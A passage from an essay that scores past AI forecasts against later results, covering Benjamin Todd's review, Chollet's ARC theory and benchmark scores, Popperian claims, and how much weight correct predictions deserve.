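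Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. This result supports Ruth's method but slightly overstates its strength, because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, for which predicting more of the same is usually right.

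Later forecasts also tended to expect too little of AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had expected the least. AI experts came closer but still underestimated progress, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd estimates that someone who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

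Todd expected faster progress than most people did, but still underestimated it. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. He did better on METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that AI can complete 80% of the time. Most forecasters thought the horizon would reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd's forecast of six hours seemed about right.

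He gives two main reasons for his errors, both to do with how to extend a curve. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, but he wasn't sure this would last, so he often made forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 10% to 12% on a benchmark as equivalent to a rise from 2% to 4%, when the equivalent rise would have been from 10% to 20%.

His largest error, of a different kind, was putting only a 7% chance on AI solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. He did so partly because he expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. Tomas relies on that gap when he dismisses Ruth's chart. In mathematics it turned out to be small, since AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026. AI researchers did even worse. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand of them, the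 median date for AI solving such a problem was about 2054, 28 years after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Todd's account is limited in that the results support his own 2025 argument that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, although he is open about his mistakes. Forecasters have also done well at times. In Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews an earlier survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted 32 milestones, and concludes that after six years they had the overall pace "just right". Forecasters seem to have been reasonably accurate while the pace was steady, and to have fallen behind when it changed.

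Forecasters have also been too sure of themselves. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about AI in 2027. On one question about competitive programming, the ranges were so narrow and far apart that at most half of them can contain the answer.

### Chollet's theory of intelligence

François Chollet had a theory of intelligence and publicly stated expectations based on it years in advance. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because engineers can produce skill by building in knowledge or giving a system enough practice. If two programs played chess equally well, but one had learned from 100 games and the other from 44 million, Chollet would call the first more intelligent.

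He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Without the weights he gives to different tasks, his formula is roughly

intelligence ≈ average of [difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)]

The average covers a range of tasks that the system learns to do well. The difficulty of generalising increases as the situations it has to handle differ more from those it has already encountered. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, so Chollet made a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which remembering old puzzles shouldn't help much with new ones. AlexNot attempted the second version, ARC-AGI-2.

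Unlike Deutsch, Chollet thinks that intelligence comes in degrees and that people can test for it. His theory doesn't require a system to choose its own problems. Chollet thought neural networks mostly handle situations close to their training data, and his theory implied that making language models larger would give them more skills without much more intelligence.

For about five years, the results were consistent with Chollet's view. GPT-3 scored 0% on the first version of ARC in 2020, and in 2024 the much more capable GPT-4o scored about 5%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it could use far more computation. Chollet accepted this as a breakthrough. He said o3 outperformed earlier models because it searched through possible lines of reasoning while working on each puzzle.

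I think he deserves a good deal of credit. He predicted that larger language models would keep failing a particular kind of task, and they did until engineers added something else. He had also long said that some sort of search would be needed. But o3 was still a language model with further training, and his theory didn't predict how soon engineers would find what to add.

The next two versions of the test did not hold up as well. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. Its scores depend partly on how many actions a system takes compared with people. Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) and the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) report the early results. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) report the later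 ones.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Leading models | Under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

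A setup is what surrounds the model during the test, such as its instructions, tools and way of keeping track of earlier moves. Under Chollet's definition, any useful knowledge that people put into the adapted setup counts as prior knowledge, so the 100% shows less intelligence than the same score would on the standard setup. Claude Fable 5.2's result is therefore better for comparing models, even though its score is lower.

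Chollet can keep his definition whatever the models score, because ARC doesn't measure how much experience they have had. They trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so they may be very skilled and still be inefficient learners. That is a reasonable view, but it would mean his theory no longer helps much in predicting which tasks they will fail. Models took about five years to do well on the first ARC, while the best models went from under 1% to 79% on ARC-AGI-3 in eight months.

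### Scoring the Popperians

Popperians are harder to score because they usually refuse to give dates or probabilities. In 2022 one of them wrote an essay for a prize offered by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation, arguing that AGI was possible but would be much harder to build than people thought, and that putting a probability on a date was prophecy. The essay still made several claims about what computers could or couldn't do.

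| Claim in the essay | Can we test it? | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Siri would not become a go-to companion any time soon | Yes | Right about Siri, but many people now use other chatbots as companions |
| Computers can't pick up implications or tone of voice | Yes | True of most systems in 2022, but current ones often do both |
| AI can't "genuinely" pass the Turing test | Only if we ignore "genuinely" | True in 2022, but models have since passed versions of it |
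| Computers are trapped within knowledge people have already created | Partly, since "knowledge" is vague | Hard to defend after the AI proofs |
| AI would not invent a game unless someone told it that it had a problem | Partly, since any prompt could count as telling it | No clear counterexample |
| AI can solve only a finite set of problems | No, since any record of solved problems is finite | None |
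| Programmers will have to program creativity, emotions, free will and consciousness to get AGI | Not until somebody builds an AGI | None |

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, 2025), for example, judges had five-minute conversations with a person and with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to act like a particular kind of person. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. The essayist could still say that it didn't *genuinely* pass, and nobody could prove otherwise without a definition of "genuinely".

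Some of these claims described the computers of 2022 and were true then. They look bad now because the essay used them as evidence that ordinary progress wasn't leading towards AGI. Most of the claims that still stand could not have been refuted yet. This is odd for an admirer of Popper, who wanted people to make claims that could turn out to be wrong.

The essay's critics did not always make clearer predictions. One reader attributed about 50% of AI's usefulness to computing power, 45% to data and only 5% to new ideas, and put an 80% chance on computing power and data still being bottlenecks in ten years. This forecast at least has a probability and a date, but in 2032 people could easily disagree about what counts as a bottleneck.

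Popperians have always said that choosing problems and criticising ideas are different from reaching a set goal, and the models' poor results on judgement and open-ended work fit that view. But the results fit Epoch AI's explanation about checkable answers just as well, and that explanation doesn't require a new theory of knowledge. Similarly, the forum post against *AI 2027* predicted no long-term unemployment from AI, and so far there has been no large effect on jobs, but Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, also expected no large effect by now.

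### How many surprises were there?

The AI experts look far better than the superforecasters on the four tests in the 2022 tournament. We can compare them by dividing the experts' probability for each outcome by the superforecasters' and multiplying the results:

(21.4 / 9.3) × (25 / 7.2) × (43.5 / 20.1) × (8.6 / 2.3) ≈ 65

If the four outcomes were independent, what happened was 65 times as probable according to the experts. But they weren't independent, because language models got better at all of these tests for much the same reasons. If we count them as one surprise, the ratio is between two and four, which is weak evidence that the experts understood AI better. Most of the forecasts in Todd's list depended on the same surprise. Chollet's record mainly covers one theory and one family of puzzles.

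People also tend to remember the forecasts that came true. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted AI's success in mathematics in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but thousands of people make predictions about AI, and some would have been right by chance. Similarly, a list of famous trends that are still going will leave out the ones that stopped. In the 1990s the clock speeds of computer processors rose about as reliably as METR's time horizons have since. They levelled off around 2004, largely because faster chips became too hot. An engineer who understood the heat problem had a reason to expect this that the chart alone didn't provide.

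Someone who predicts benchmark scores well may still be wrong about AGI. In the tournament, short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with people's views on the risks of the next century, so we can't use the scores so far to decide whose long-term views to trust. One remaining question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Ruth and Tomas could both accept Bostrom's answer as settling the bet and still disagree about whether he was right.
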